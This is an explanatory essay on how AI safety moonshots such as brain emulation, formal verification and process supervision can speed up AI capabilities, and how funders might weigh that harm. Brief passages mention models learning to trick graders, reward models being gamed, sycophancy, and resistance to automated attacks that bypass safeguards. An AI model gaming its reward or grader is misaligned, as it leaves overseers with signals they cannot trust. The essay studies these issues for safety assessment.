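# How AI safety moonshots can speed up AI capabilities, and how to count the harm

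## What safety moonshots are and how they can speed up AI

An AI safety moonshot is a project to make advanced AI safe that is unlikely to fully succeed but would have a very large payoff if it did. Some moonshots can reach their goal only through discoveries that would also make AI more powerful. If such a project stalls partway, AI developers may use those discoveries even though the project never delivers its safety benefit. Researchers and funders disagree about how often this happens, how much damage it does, and whether it should count against a project at all.

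Capabilities are what AI systems can do, whether or not they do what people want. Alignment has no settled definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common one, that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intend. In practice, most research works only on behaviour, because scientists do not yet know what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. That makes alignment hard to separate from capability. A system that follows instructions more reliably is better aligned, but it can also do more for its users. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one conception of alignment as simply making a system better at the tasks people give it.

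A capability spillover is an advance in AI capabilities that comes from safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls it a capabilities externality and uses truthfulness as one example. Researchers can make a model more truthful by making it more honest, or by calibrating it so that its confidence matches how often it is right. But they can also raise its truthfulness score by making it more accurate, which makes it more capable. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.

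Safety work can speed up capabilities because a safer system is more useful to its owners, who also want to avoid accidents. This effect could be large. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research, so alignment difficulties may hold capabilities back. Safety work can also require new capabilities. *When is AI safety research harmful* observes that a system that learns what people value from examples may need a very good model of human psychology. Building that model could take substantial advances in AI.

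The speed-up is how much earlier a given level of AI capability arrives because of a project, measured in days or weeks. If developers reach some level on 1 March and would have reached it on 15 March without the project, the speed-up is two weeks.

### Why funders accept a high chance of failure

Philanthropists who back speculative work often practise hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a rare, very large success. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, said in 2016 that it was open to projects more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough. Its *Hits-Based Giving* compares two $1 million grants. One will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing. The funder regards them as equally promising, since 0.1 × 5,000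 = 500.

The example assumes that a failed grant does no harm. If each failure instead causes 100 deaths, the risky grant saves an expected net 0.1 × 5,000 − 0.9 × 100 = 410 lives. At about 556 deaths per failure, the expected net gain is zero. Because failures are nine times as common as successes here, the harm from each failure greatly affects the grant's value.

A reader commenting on the essay *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* objects to the usual comparison with venture capital. Shareholders in a limited company cannot lose more than they put in, however much damage the company does, and a prospector cannot find a negative amount of gold. But an AI safety project can leave the world worse off, for instance by bringing powerful AI closer. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that failed bets can have real downsides, considers how much damage a badly misguided project could do, and looks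 for projects in which even partial success would be valuable. Some safety moonshots fit that last preference poorly, because partial success may be their worst outcome.

### How a stalled project can be worse than none

Partial success can be the worst outcome only if the part of the work that adds capability comes before the part that adds safety, and somebody can use the capability part.

A moonshot is likely to produce capability gains early, because a guarantee of safety tends to need nearly all of its pieces, since one gap can void it, while a single piece may already make some AI system stronger. Capability is also easier to measure. Researchers can score a system on whether it completes a task, but they have no comparable score for whether it would behave well in untested situations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives this as a reason why safety research may be harder to accelerate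 than capabilities research. Because safety is hard to measure, a moonshot team that does not understand some component will also be tempted to use whatever performs well, which may make the system more capable without making it safer.

AI developers are better equipped to exploit a partial result than the safety team that produced it, because they have the computing power and employ engineers to turn ideas into better models. The safety team has to carry on until the whole project works, which could take many years, and it may run out of money first. Secrecy helps only to a limited extent, because staff change jobs and other people can learn where to look just from hearing that something is possible.

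When all these conditions hold, a project that gets halfway does more harm than one that discovers nothing. The failed project only wastes money, but the half-finished one gives developers an advance without a working safeguard to offset it. A project's value rises above zero only near the end, and few moonshots get that far. But the conditions often fail to hold. Developers may have no use for the partial result or may already have something better, and a half-finished safety tool can sometimes protect people by itself. The argument is therefore a reason to examine each project closely, but not to reject moonshots as a class.

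Brain emulation, formal verification and world models could each speed up AI in a different way. A whole brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Supporters hope it would have human values because it would in effect be a person. Researchers would probably have to produce partial brain emulations first, which are working models of some part or aspect of the brain, or the knowledge needed to build such models. AI developers might then use these.

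Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Its advocates want proofs that critical software, and perhaps one day AI systems, cannot behave in certain harmful ways. The work relies on proof checkers, programs such as Lean that accept a formal proof only if every step is valid. Developers can also use these programs to grade an AI's mathematics automatically during training.

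A world model predicts what will happen in some part of the world, including the effects of actions. A safety team could use one to predict the consequences of an AI's proposed action before allowing it, and a developer could use the same model to help an AI plan. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that an agent with a better world model is more capable in general and may also cause fewer unintended consequences.

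### Why an earlier arrival could do harm

A spillover does harm only if the arrival date of powerful AI matters. The usual reason given is that safety research needs time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the danger begins when the most advanced systems become more capable than any that researchers know how to make safe. Faster development also gives researchers less time to use each generation of AI for safety work before a stronger one replaces it. If progress doubles in speed, they have half as long.

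Hiring more researchers could make up some, but perhaps not all, of the lost time. The essay *A note about differential technological development* separates alignment work that many people can do at once, such as observing how existing systems behave, from work that must happen in sequence, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. In its toy model, the sequential work takes 25 years. Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is 26 years away. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24 years, too few for the sequential work, even if the project completes all 900 years' worth of the work that can be done at once.

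Two years is a huge speed-up, and it looks decisive because the toy model has a sharp threshold. To estimate the effect of a smaller speed-up, suppose the sequential work will finish on a fixed date and AGI is equally likely to arrive in any week of the twenty years around that date. Moving AGI one week earlier then changes the outcome only if it would otherwise have arrived in the week just after the work finished, which has about a one in a thousand chance. That chance is small, but it is not obviously negligible when human extinction is a possible outcome. Nobody knows how much of the work is sequential, or how much of it AI systems could take over.

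Institutions need time as well. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that if AI advances faster, workers could lose their jobs before they can retrain, and policymakers in a hurry could adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project, argues more generally in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings.

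Stronger AI would help with some of this preparation but do little for the rest. The essay *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* lists efforts that the earlier arrival of stronger AI would cut short, including campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new alignment technique and developing ways to verify how others use computing power. One commenter on the essay doubts that getting a better model six months early would do much to help a bill through Congress.

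Some people reject the worry because they think the effect is tiny. Another participant in that discussion argues that AI companies already push so hard on general capabilities that a safety project can add very little. Others think that earlier can be better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that for people alive now, with 170,000 dying every day, getting superintelligence soon is often worth even a high risk of catastrophe.

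### Differential technological development

Bostrom had also supplied the idea behind much of this debate in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because some country or company would get round any ban. But people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, he favoured promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, since it could help against other dangers and humanity would have to face its risks at some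 point anyway.

A safety moonshot with a spillover speeds up both protective and hazardous work, so anyone assessing it needs a rule for weighing the two. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose that safety researchers improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and that the more cautious among them try not to raise general capabilities at all. *A note about differential technological development* is stricter, and rejects the common defence that a project does good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. If sequential work is the bottleneck, progress on work that many people could have shared cannot make up for the years lost to faster capabilities progress, even if the project advances alignment much more than capabilities. Someone who expects little of the remaining work to be sequential has much less reason to reject such a project.

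It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reports that well-informed people confidently disagree, some calling a technology obviously defensive and others calling the same one obviously offensive. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, as Bostrom did in 2002, and thinks some alignment work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. He recommends regular reassessment by independent people.

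A reader's comment on *A note about differential technological development* gives a good reason for the independence. Most of the ways a project might help alignment have not happened yet, so a researcher can argue for almost any verdict, and will want to conclude that their own work does good.

### What an assessor has to ask

The questions build on one another, so an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. For instance, if developers could use nothing from the project, there is no speed-up to estimate.

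1. Which parts of the project could AI developers use, and would those parts appear before the safety benefit does?
2. How replaceable are those parts? That is, would others have produced the same results soon anyway?
3. How many days or weeks sooner would a given level of AI capability arrive because of the project?
4. How much harm would a speed-up of that size do, and should the assessor subtract it from the project's expected benefit (netting out)?
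5. Could the team keep the usable parts from spreading and still finish the project?
6. Is the remaining harm large enough to change the decision, given what else the same people and money could do?

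## Finding the parts of a project that AI developers could use

Before a large project reaches its goal, it has to produce other things, such as data, software, trained models, theories and people who know how to do something new. To find out which of these could speed up AI, an assessor can take the project's plan and go through five steps:

1. List every output the project must produce on the way, including those the team thinks of as mere preparation.
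2. For each output, name the people who could use it to make AI more capable.
3. Estimate how soon they could do so.
4. Decide whether the output would help them without the rest of the project.
5. Decide whether developers need it to build powerful AI at all.

Suppose a team wants to build a detector that reliably shows when an AI system is lying. The team will need software for running thousands of experiments on models, a large collection of cases in which models lied, and a way to read a model's internal workings. Any developer could use the software as soon as it was released, even if the detector never worked. Most developers would have little use for the collection of lies. The method for reading a model's internals is harder to judge, because a developer who can see why a model makes mistakes may be able to correct them. An assessor might therefore worry most about the software, which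 the team may not have considered one of the project's results.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because an output that improves nothing today may still matter later. If the next kind of powerful AI needs several new parts, each part may be of little use until the others exist. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares this to a game in which players unlock technologies, and do so faster when they already have the prerequisites. Whether research does more good than harm then depends on what everyone else has unlocked. A result that is harmless now could become harmful in three years, so an assessor should repeat the exercise during a long project.

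Few outputs will be purely safe or purely dangerous. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* suggests comparing how much a technique shortens the time to powerful AI with how much it improves the chance that things go well, rather than forcing a yes or no. This ratio helps in choosing between similar projects, but it is less useful for deciding whether to fund a moonshot, which may speed up AI without improving that chance.

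### How outputs reach developers

*Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that no simple trick tells researchers which areas of AI are safe to advance. They have to think about who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. Outputs can reach developers by at least six routes:

- Published ideas cost almost nothing to copy. Their effect depends on who publishes them: an unknown researcher may describe the next breakthrough correctly and persuade nobody, while a leading laboratory can redirect the whole field with one paper and some working code.
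- Tools include software, datasets and measuring instruments. Other people can use them without knowing or caring what the project was for.
- Training tasks and reward signals let a developer improve a model by trial and error. Anything that automatically separates good answers from bad ones will serve, even if the safety team built it only to test models.
- Staff who leave take with them what the team never wrote down, including which approaches failed.
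- Proof that something can be done makes it less risky to try. A company that would not bet $100 million on an uncertain idea may spend it on copying one that works.
- Products that attract investment speed up AI by paying for chips and engineers, who can then work on anything. RLHF is a common example, because it made language models easier to direct and so easier to sell.

Tan, who writes about alignment research, guessed in May 2026 that AI companies have alignment findings they can never publish, because the findings are too close to secrets about how they train their models. If so, companies can use whatever outside safety researchers publish, but the outsiders get less in return.

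### Results that developers need anyway

The fifth step rests on an argument by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. He has complained for years that researchers publish results they know alignment requires without noticing that building AGI requires them too. If AGI requires a result, someone would have published it before AGI arrived, and alignment researchers would have had it anyway. Publishing it early may only bring AGI closer.

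How much this matters depends on what else is holding AGI back. Suppose that without a safety team's work, others would find a result in year five and AGI would arrive in year nine. The team publishes the result in year two instead. If only this result was holding developers back, AGI now arrives in year six. Alignment researchers still have four years to work with the result, but three fewer years for their other work. If a shortage of chips would have delayed AGI until year nine anyway, they get seven years with the result and lose no time for other work. So when developers need a result, the assessor should also ask whether something else would delay AGI even if they had it.

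Hendrycks and Mazeika give similar advice for a different reason. They argue that plenty of people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for the resulting advances and then use them. This is their reply to researchers who say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems.

Byrnes thinks other safety questions carry much less risk. His main example is what an AI should be rewarded for. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* uses the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that gets better at winning if it earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but gets better at losing if a programmer swaps the two numbers and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Capability researchers work almost entirely on the algorithm. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement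 learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. Developers can build a powerful AI without finding a reward that would make it care about people, so safety researchers cannot count on others to find one, and publishing it would help developers little. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* applies similar reasoning to maps of the brain, which might reveal more about motivation than about learning.

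The distinction is less clear for today's language models. Their developers often use one model to grade another's answers during training, and if the second model learns to trick the grader, the product gets worse. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* therefore counts making such graders harder to trick as ordinary capabilities work. An assessor should assume that developers want research on more reliable grading now, but that they mostly ignore research on what a powerful AI ought to care about.

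Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who argues that brain emulation research is harmful by default, accepts that Byrnes's work on rewards is probably safe and worth somebody's time, but expects it to fail, partly because it is safe. Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody can understand what values are without understanding reflective stability, which is whether a mind keeps its values as it thinks about and changes itself. That requires studying how intelligence works at its core, and the resulting knowledge would help AI developers. Byrnes thinks this standard is too high. He argues that each generation hands the world to its children without any guarantee of what they will do, and he would be content to give an AI a good disposition. Benson-Tilsen answers that children share our values because they are human, and that designing a mind from scratch is a different problem.

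If Benson-Tilsen is right, the five steps will favour projects that avoid the hard part of alignment. A clean result shows only that a project is unlikely to do this kind of harm, so the assessor has to judge separately whether it would do any good.

The two also disagree about whether anyone can do such screening well. Benson-Tilsen points out that many people have promised a lot of alignment progress for a slight speed-up, with bad results that funders did not foresee. He thinks some of these trades may be good, but that funders who cannot recognise the good ones should fund something else. Byrnes calls this an overreaction, because a poor record does not refute a particular argument. He adds that a ban on even the smallest speed-up would stop almost all published alignment work, including a paper Benson-Tilsen co-wrote on logical induction (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements).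 Benson-Tilsen agrees that the ban would have stopped that paper, and now thinks it probably should not have been published. The poor record is at least a reason to expect more than a plausible story from people proposing a project.

### Two formal tools

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own papers. Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Two require written answers: how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and, as devil's advocate, how it might hasten general capabilities or existential risks. The other four are boxes to tick if the work

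- advances tasks that capabilities researchers already study;
- helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions;
- concerns a skill that, in people, goes with general cognitive ability or education;
- improves safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities.

No single answer settles the matter. Hendrycks and Mazeika also advise researchers to test whether a method raises a safety score and whether it raises an ordinary score, such as accuracy at recognising images.

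As an example, Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in the questionnaire for a paper on adversarial training, in which researchers train a network on inputs altered to fool it. They leave all four boxes empty because the method made image classifiers harder to fool but less accurate on normal images. They mention that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models, but they do not count this because it was a one-off gain and not part of the paper. That is a fair way to judge one paper, but the funder of a moonshot needs to know what other people will do with its results, and only the devil's-advocate question touches on that. None of the six questions covers when each output would appear or whether others would soon have produced it.

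Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. Their title refers to the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. They looked at benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and checked whether models that are more capable in general also get better safety scores. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
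2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differed most. This sum became each model's capabilities score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models.
3. They turned round some safety scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

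Spearman's correlation measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is 100% if they are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, it equals 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, D is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Some of the safety benchmarks came out higher than that:

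| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated attempts to bypass its safeguards | −28.4% |
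| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks studied were closely tied to capability, so a laboratory could improve its scores on them just by training a larger model. The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse, for instance by being more sycophantic.

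Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which safety work is distinct from capabilities work, which would count against the five steps as well. Their best evidence is that tests with similar descriptions gave very different results. Two measures of calibration, for example, had correlations with accuracy of 20.1% and 95.5% in chat models. An assessor should therefore measure whatever can be measured. But Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models get better safety scores, and an assessor of spillovers mostly needs to know whether safety work improves capability. Suppose a team reduces sycophancy by inventing a much cheaper way to train models on feedback. The sycophancy benchmark would still have a strongly negative correlation with capability, even though developers could use the method for anything.

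The test also needs a benchmark and many existing models, so nobody can apply it to a brain emulation that does not exist yet. Its results also go out of date. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older robustness benchmarks once measured something distinct from general performance but no longer do, and they recommend rechecking regularly. The models they tested, such as Llama 3, are now far behind the best. The method is most useful when a project reports progress on a safety benchmark, because the assessor can then ask whether a larger model would have made the same progress without the project.

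### Process supervision as a test case

Ren and colleagues complain that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight", a term for supervising AI systems that people cannot fully check, to describe giving feedback on a model's reasoning and improving its mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known work of this kind. It was an ordinary research project, much smaller than a moonshot, but it is a good test of the five steps because several years of later work now show how other people used its results.

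Lightman and colleagues compared two ways to train a reward model, a model that scores another model's answers. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision trains it on whether each step of the reasoning is right, so it can catch a solution that reaches the correct answer by luck. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To save effort, the researchers mostly showed the labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful.

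The process-supervised model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores about 82%. If one of the ten drops to 20%, the score falls to about 17%.

To test the reward models, the researchers had GPT-4 write many solutions to each of 500 new problems and used each reward model to pick one. The process-supervised model's picks were right 78.2% of the time. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and it fell further behind the process-supervised model as the number of solutions grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model scored 72.9% and the outcome-supervised one 63.8%. These comparisons were unfair because the two models had trained on different data. When the researchers repeated the comparison with small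 models trained on identical solutions, process supervision again did better.

An alignment tax is the capability lost by making an AI safer. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, since it performs better than outcome supervision and, in their view, is safer. They argued that process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse and can follow, whereas outcome supervision may teach a model to exploit flaws in the reward. They hoped that better performance would encourage developers to adopt the safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) qualifies the claim of a negative tax with "at least in the math domain".

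The experiments in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* support only half of this claim. One reader objected that they show a gain in capability and connect it to safety only by analogy. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train GPT-4 to reason differently, so they did not test whether the method produces a model whose reasoning is safer or easier to follow. They present the better performance as a negative alignment tax, but someone worried about speed-up would count it as a capability spillover.

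The first four steps would have identified most of this in advance:

| Output | Who could use it, and how soon | Useful without the rest? | Do developers need it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that feedback on steps works better | Anyone training models to reason, at once | Yes | They need better reasoning, but may get it another way |
| Public dataset of 800,000 labels | Groups that cannot afford their own, at once | Yes | No, other sources of labels would do |
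| Trained reward model | OpenAI at once; others after training their own | Yes, it picks better answers | They need some way to judge answers |
| Method for choosing what to label | Anyone paying for labels, at once | Yes | No, it mainly saves money |
| Evidence that the trained model reasons more safely | Nobody, because the project did not produce it | – | – |

Other researchers were close behind, or even ahead. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had compared the same two methods on primary-school mathematics and found that both gave similar final results. The spillover was easy to use, but it was also fairly replaceable, which would limit the speed-up.

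Developers of reasoning methods took up the work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists it among cheap ways to improve existing models and reports a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision. Researchers soon found ways to replace the human labels, which were the expensive part. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four methods that produce the step labels automatically, by sampling.

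It is much harder to show that process supervision led to the reasoning models that followed. In published research, most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only the outcome, and step-level scores are often noisy, according to *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that a reward model trained on steps can itself be gamed, unlike an automatic check of the final answer. This suggests that the direct speed-up was modest, and so was the hoped-for safety benefit, which depended on developers adopting the method.

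However, companies keep much of their training private and may reward individual steps in ways that outsiders cannot see. The project may also have convinced OpenAI or its competitors that step-by-step reasoning was worth more investment, but published papers cannot show whether it did or how large the effect was.

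## Brain emulation research and brain-inspired AI

Brain emulation is harder to judge than process supervision, because most of what a project would produce on the way does not exist yet.

Emulation is attractive because a good enough copy of a person would already have human values, so nobody would have to work out what those values are or how to build them into a machine. The emulated person could also run on faster computers, copy themselves and perhaps improve their own mind. Benson-Tilsen opposes emulation research, but he accepts that an emulated person might become capable enough to stop anyone from building an AI that kills everyone. Power could corrupt such a person, or they could damage their values while changing their own mind. Benson-Tilsen thinks these risks would be worth taking because he considers extinction likely otherwise. One reader is less hopeful and points out that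 people with great power over others have rarely treated them well.

Emulating a brain requires scanning it to record which neurons connect to which and how strongly, and working out the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 170 trillion synapses, the contact points through which neurons signal to each other. One of today's electron microscopes would take about 80 years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning it would take about 190,000 machine-years, though newer optical methods might cut that to 16,000. Working out the rules may be even harder. Biologists have had a complete map of the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, for nearly forty years and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully.

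In *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press, Max Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. He guesses that the first human emulation could cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years after that. Many people expect AGI much sooner, so a project could fail by finishing too late even if its science worked.

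### The early worry about brain-inspired AI

People who worry about AI have long liked the idea of brain emulation arriving before AGI, but doubted that it would. The report of a workshop at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, expressed roughly this view. The difficulty is that researchers who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would probably already understand it well enough to build an AI on the same principles, and somebody would build one. Such brain-inspired AI, often called neuromorphic AI, could have much of the brain's power without any particular person's values.

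In 2013, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg concluded that whether brain emulation was dangerous probably depended on the order in which researchers made their discoveries. Their main concern was how emulations would affect politics and the balance of power. They thought, though only weakly, that it might be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. They also tentatively favoured open science and open-source software, provided that the computers running emulations could be kept secure. However, open publication increases the risk of spillovers, because it is the easiest way for a half-finished emulation to reach AI developers.

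Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known version of the worry. He considered three supposed advantages of emulation: people would understand its abilities better than those of an artificial mind, it would inherit human motives, and it would lead to a slower transition. He weighed these against what he called a technology coupling, in which work on one technology tends to produce another. A push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI, which he thought could be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Even if emulation came first, humanity would probably have to survive a second, later transition to artificial superintelligence.

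When Bostrom wrote, emulation research could plausibly have led to the first AGI. Language models have since advanced quickly with little help from neuroscience. The main worry now is that brain research would supply something existing AI systems lack.

### Benson-Tilsen's argument

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen turned the worry into a case against the whole field. He counts as emulation research anything that helps people reproduce, in a computer, the algorithms that make humans intelligent. A partial emulation, in his sense, need not look or behave like a brain. A model that accurately predicted a single neuron's behaviour over a long period would count, and so would the tools and knowledge needed to build it. His argument has four premises:

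1. Progress will be gradual. A project will start with expensive, noisy and incomplete results and slowly improve them, rather than leap from no data to a finished emulation.
2. Some features of the brain are much harder to capture than others. Instruments reach some areas more easily, some types of cell are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days.
3. AI developers can use whatever the project has captured so far. Finding uses for pieces of intelligence is their job, and they can combine a new piece with everything they already have.
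4. An incomplete emulation cannot be relied on to have human values. Many features of the brain probably have to be right before a copy cares about people as the original did.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that solving almost all of the problems would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. Most projects that make serious progress will end up in that range, so he considers the research harmful by default.

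He supports the third premise by asking why anyone would want an emulation in a world that already has powerful AI. To stop those AI systems, the emulated person must be able to do something the systems cannot. But then the project must have put this ability, or most of it, into a computer some time before it finished.

Benson-Tilsen expects the problem to get worse when a project runs short of data, as a human brain project almost certainly would. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that recording the activity of every cell in a human brain will probably never be feasible. It recommends starting with small animals, whose brains researchers can both map and record. Researchers could use these data to build models that predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry, and then apply the models to larger brains.

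Benson-Tilsen objects that a team that uses machine learning to fill such gaps adds capability that did not come from a human. Testing whether a system performs well is much easier than testing whether it works as a person does, so training will tend to find components that perform well rather than the ones people have. He imagines an emulation that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then less and less like one as its artificial learning rules take effect. The system would be more capable than the unfinished emulation but less human, and AI developers could copy the method. The objection is strong when a team trains the whole system to perform well, but weaker when the team only fits models to recordings of real neurons, because that training rewards matching the recordings.

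Supporters of emulation have proposed shortcuts. One is to emulate only the brain's fast electrical signals and ignore the slow chemistry by which neurons learn. Benson-Tilsen replies that such an emulation could not form new concepts or lasting memories, and would be about as useful as a language model. Another is to copy the brain without trying to understand it, and to share nothing unless the copy works. He doubts this could succeed, because proposals for making emulation easier usually depend on understanding some part of the brain well enough to simplify it. He also thinks it unlikely that a project working in secret could complete an emulation.

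### How well the premises hold

Brain mapping has been gradual. Researchers mapped the worm in the 1980s, the brain of a fruit fly larva in 2023, that of an adult female fly in 2024, and the brain and nerve cord of a male fly in 2026. One of Benson-Tilsen's critics sees gradual progress as an advantage, because a team can compare an emulated mouse with real mice before it moves on to monkeys, whereas alignment researchers often cannot tell whether they are making progress. The critic adds that an emulated mouse would never run out of control. Benson-Tilsen worries more that somebody else would take the emulated mouse's cortex, the outer part of the brain, make it many times larger and train it like any other network.

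The second premise is also well founded. Neurons signal to each other within milliseconds, and scientists have had good equations for these signals for decades. Synapses grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days and weeks, through molecular processes that scientists understand much less well. To watch a synapse change over a day, researchers would have to examine a living brain repeatedly in very fine detail, but the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue.

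However, this difference in difficulty also suggests that the lower end of Benson-Tilsen's range is too low. The fast signals are the easiest part to capture, and he thinks an emulation of these alone would offer little that language models do not. A project could therefore solve far more than 5% of its problems before it had anything developers wanted. It would become much more dangerous once its researchers learned how neurons change over hours and days, so an assessor should examine that part of the plan most closely.

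The third premise is the most doubtful. Running a detailed human emulation at normal speed might take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip widely used for AI, and cost around $40,000 an hour. Developers would have no reason to pay that much for an ordinary human mind. They would want a cheaper program based on the same principles, and they would need to understand the brain they had copied to write one. Byrnes compares emulating a brain to emulating Pong, a video game from 1972. Even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate every transistor in the original machine in real time, but a program that follows the rules of the game is easy to run.

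Benson-Tilsen's reason for the third premise also leaves out the possibility that people might want an emulation because they trust it, not because it can do something that AI cannot. A trusted but weaker mind would probably matter only if governments had paused the development of stronger AI. But a leak could do more harm during a pause. Benson-Tilsen points out that governments would find it hard to stop research that needs only ideas and a little computing power, so a new algorithm from the brain could undermine the pause.

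As for the fourth premise, an emulation might be useful for safety before it was complete. One researcher suggests using emulations that stay accurate for a limited time, restarting them when that time runs out, and dividing large tasks among many copies. Benson-Tilsen thinks two minutes of accuracy would be far too little. He guesses that the scheme starts to become plausible at five or ten hours and that a month would probably be enough. The benefit might therefore come earlier, but perhaps not much earlier, because he expects six months of accuracy to be about as hard to achieve as an emulation that lasts indefinitely.

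Benson-Tilsen says that his opinions are recent and that he is no expert in neuroscience. He accepts that the argument could fail if

- there is a short, direct route to a complete emulation;
- an emulation of electrical activity alone, without learning, turns out to be useful and fairly easy to make;
- the research maps the brain without working out how it learns;
- AI developers find partial emulations much harder to exploit than he expects.

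### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain

The exception for mapping matters most in practice, because Byrnes thinks some mapping work is among the best things anyone could do for AI safety. He agrees with much of Benson-Tilsen's argument, and he would guess that a brain emulation project was harmful on balance if he knew no details about it. But he argued for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, in 2023, and he defended that argument in a discussion with Benson-Tilsen in 2026.

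Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and parts that supply innate drives. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the core of drives such as hunger and the need for company. This division resembles the one in reinforcement learning between the learning algorithm and the reward.

He wants scientists to understand the brain's drives long before they understand how it learns. If they learn these things in the reverse order, people will experiment with algorithms powerful enough for AGI without knowing how to make them compassionate. He thinks neuroscience is currently proceeding in the wrong order, because almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the parts of the brain that learn. The cortex, which is one of those parts, is also easier to understand because its structure is similar throughout.

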